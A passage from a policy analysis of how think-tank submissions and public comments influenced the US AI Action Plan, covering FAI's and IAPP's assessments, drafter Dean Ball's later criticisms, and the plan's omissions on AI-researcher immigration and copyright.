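Shared outlook is also a weak explanation for agreement between the submissions and the plan on subjects Ball didn't know well. He wrote in his essay that the physical side of AI, including energy and factories, was mostly "not my specialty". Yet one of the plan's three pillars is about infrastructure, and he remembered the comments on electricity for data centres as the most useful. Submissions that gave him new information had a better chance of changing the plan than those that repeated his views.

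Some of the plan's contents owed little to Ball or the comments. For example, Trump had already signed an order on DNA screening in May. Other decisions may have depended on events inside the White House. In late May, Rubio reorganized the National Security Council (NSC), and much of its work on AI passed to OSTP, Ball told Statecraft. IFP and FAI had both proposed new work for the NSC. The reorganization may help explain why the plan didn't adopt those proposals, though it isn't clear they were ever in the draft.

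A shared outlook probably decided the plan's general direction on testing and open models, while the comments probably supplied details in fields that were new to Ball. The evidence for the comments' role is weaker because it comes mostly from one interview.

### FAI's claims of agreement

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published its response, *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), the day after the plan came out. The response described the plan's measures on scientific data, automated laboratories and focused research organizations (teams set up to solve a single scientific problem) as "in line with" FAI's submission. It said the plan's support for open models "parallels" FAI's recommendations, and it welcomed the "nod" to location checks, which its author had long advocated.

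These careful words don't amount to a claim that FAI caused anything. FAI also credited work outside its submission. It traced the plan's packages of American AI exports to an earlier paper by its own researchers, and many of the permitting measures to Thomas Hochman, its director of infrastructure policy. Think tanks publish all year, and a 15-page submission often summarizes what they have already told officials.

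FAI's assessment of the plan was generous in places. It described the plan's information-sharing centre as a channel between the leading AI companies and the government, although under the plan it is mainly for operators of critical infrastructure. FAI also rehired the plan's main drafter 18 days later. But it criticized the plan for having no strategy on AI-enabled surveillance, and said AI companies shouldn't be able to leave out or delay information the government needs. The reporting duties it had requested were meant to prevent this.

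### IAPP's comparison

IAPP compared the plan with comments from some 755 organizations and found three large areas of agreement: education and training for work with AI, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and the private sector. These are too general to show that the submissions influenced the plan, because almost any AI plan would include them. IAPP noted that Biden's order had also covered training.

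Where the administration had strong political views of its own, the number of comments on the other side made little difference. Many organizations wanted the government to keep or extend NIST's risk framework, but the plan ordered a revision. Few had made "woke AI" a priority, yet it became one of the plan's main concerns and the subject of an executive order. Organizations often asked for a federal privacy law and for limits on high-risk uses of AI, and got neither.

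IAPP also counted the plan's treatment of state laws as a departure from the comments. The plan directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds. But at least one think tank had asked for something similar. The Abundance Institute (2025) wanted agencies to explain when a state's AI regulations would make the state ineligible for federal money, including subsidies for chip factories and broadband.

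A rare request that appears in the plan is better evidence of influence than a common one. But Congress had been debating a moratorium on state AI laws, which was another obvious source for this idea. IAPP saw the passage as an attempt to get as close to a moratorium as possible without legislation.

### Ball's criticisms a year later

By June 2026, Ball was more critical of his own work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said the plan reads more like three dozen separate objectives than a single strategy, and that with two more months he would have concentrated on tying it together. He also said he would have been more explicit that the plan was about general-purpose agents able to do all kinds of work.

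He regretted cutting detailed studies of particular sectors for lack of time. One would have covered what the health department could do about hospital records, and another how the Department of Veterans Affairs could experiment with AI in its own hospitals. The plan also contained little about AI governance, a large part of his work before and after. He said this was because the subject was politically difficult inside the administration and because he thought most of it belonged in legislation, which the plan was not supposed to discuss.

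Ball put the plan at 30% to 40% complete, counting classified work that outsiders can't see. He thought lower-level officials were carrying it out well but senior officials were not, because cabinet secretaries don't consult it in a crisis. His main example was the government's decision to impose export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, after it had promised in the plan to spread American AI around the world. He was about to join a company that sells such models abroad, so he had an interest in the question, but the controls did conflict with that promise.

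If he is right, a think tank that got a sentence into the plan gained influence over the officials who work from it, but much less over the people at the top. His explanations for what he left out suggest that lack of time, internal politics or the limits of executive power could keep a proposal out of the plan, however good the submission.

### Two omissions

IFP wanted easier visas for AI researchers, and FAI proposed an "AI Talent Network" of close allies that would help attract researchers to the United States. Both organizations had access to Ball, but the plan has nothing on easier visas for AI researchers. IFP found that immigration reform was a common request in the comments, so lack of demand can't explain the omission.

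Legal limits only partly explain why the plan omits immigration. Congress caps many types of visa, but agencies decide much about who qualifies and how long an application takes. The plan could have told them to give priority to AI researchers. Ball's own interests may have played a role, since his post-election essay doesn't discuss immigration. However, he described that essay as incomplete and later added many other subjects.

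Politics most likely explains why the plan left out IFP's immigration proposal. Trump had campaigned on restricting immigration, and staff knew what he expected of them. Ball recalled in Statecraft that the personnel office asked applicants whether they could predict the president's position on an issue they had never discussed with him. If the drafters could predict his position on this proposal, they could have dropped it without anyone formally rejecting it.

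That explanation doesn't work for copyright. FAI wanted the government to "zealously defend" the right to train AI on copyrighted material as fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Large AI companies wanted the same protection. Trump agreed, at least in general, arguing in his speech announcing the plan that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation, as IAPP reported. Despite this support and FAI's good access, the plan doesn't mention copyright.

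The limits of executive power explain more about how the plan handled fair use. Courts decide what counts as fair use, and only Congress can rewrite the law, while the plan was supposed to contain actions agencies could take immediately. But the drafters could still have directed the Justice Department to argue for fair use in court.

The drafters may also have wanted to avoid a fight over copyright. It was the main worry of the individuals who commented, and some of the president's own supporters distrust large technology companies. If the individual comments had any effect, it may have been to keep a sentence about copyright out of the plan. This cannot be tested, because the drafters would also have left copyright out if they had considered it a matter for the courts. The omission did the companies little harm, since they could keep training their models while the lawsuits went on.
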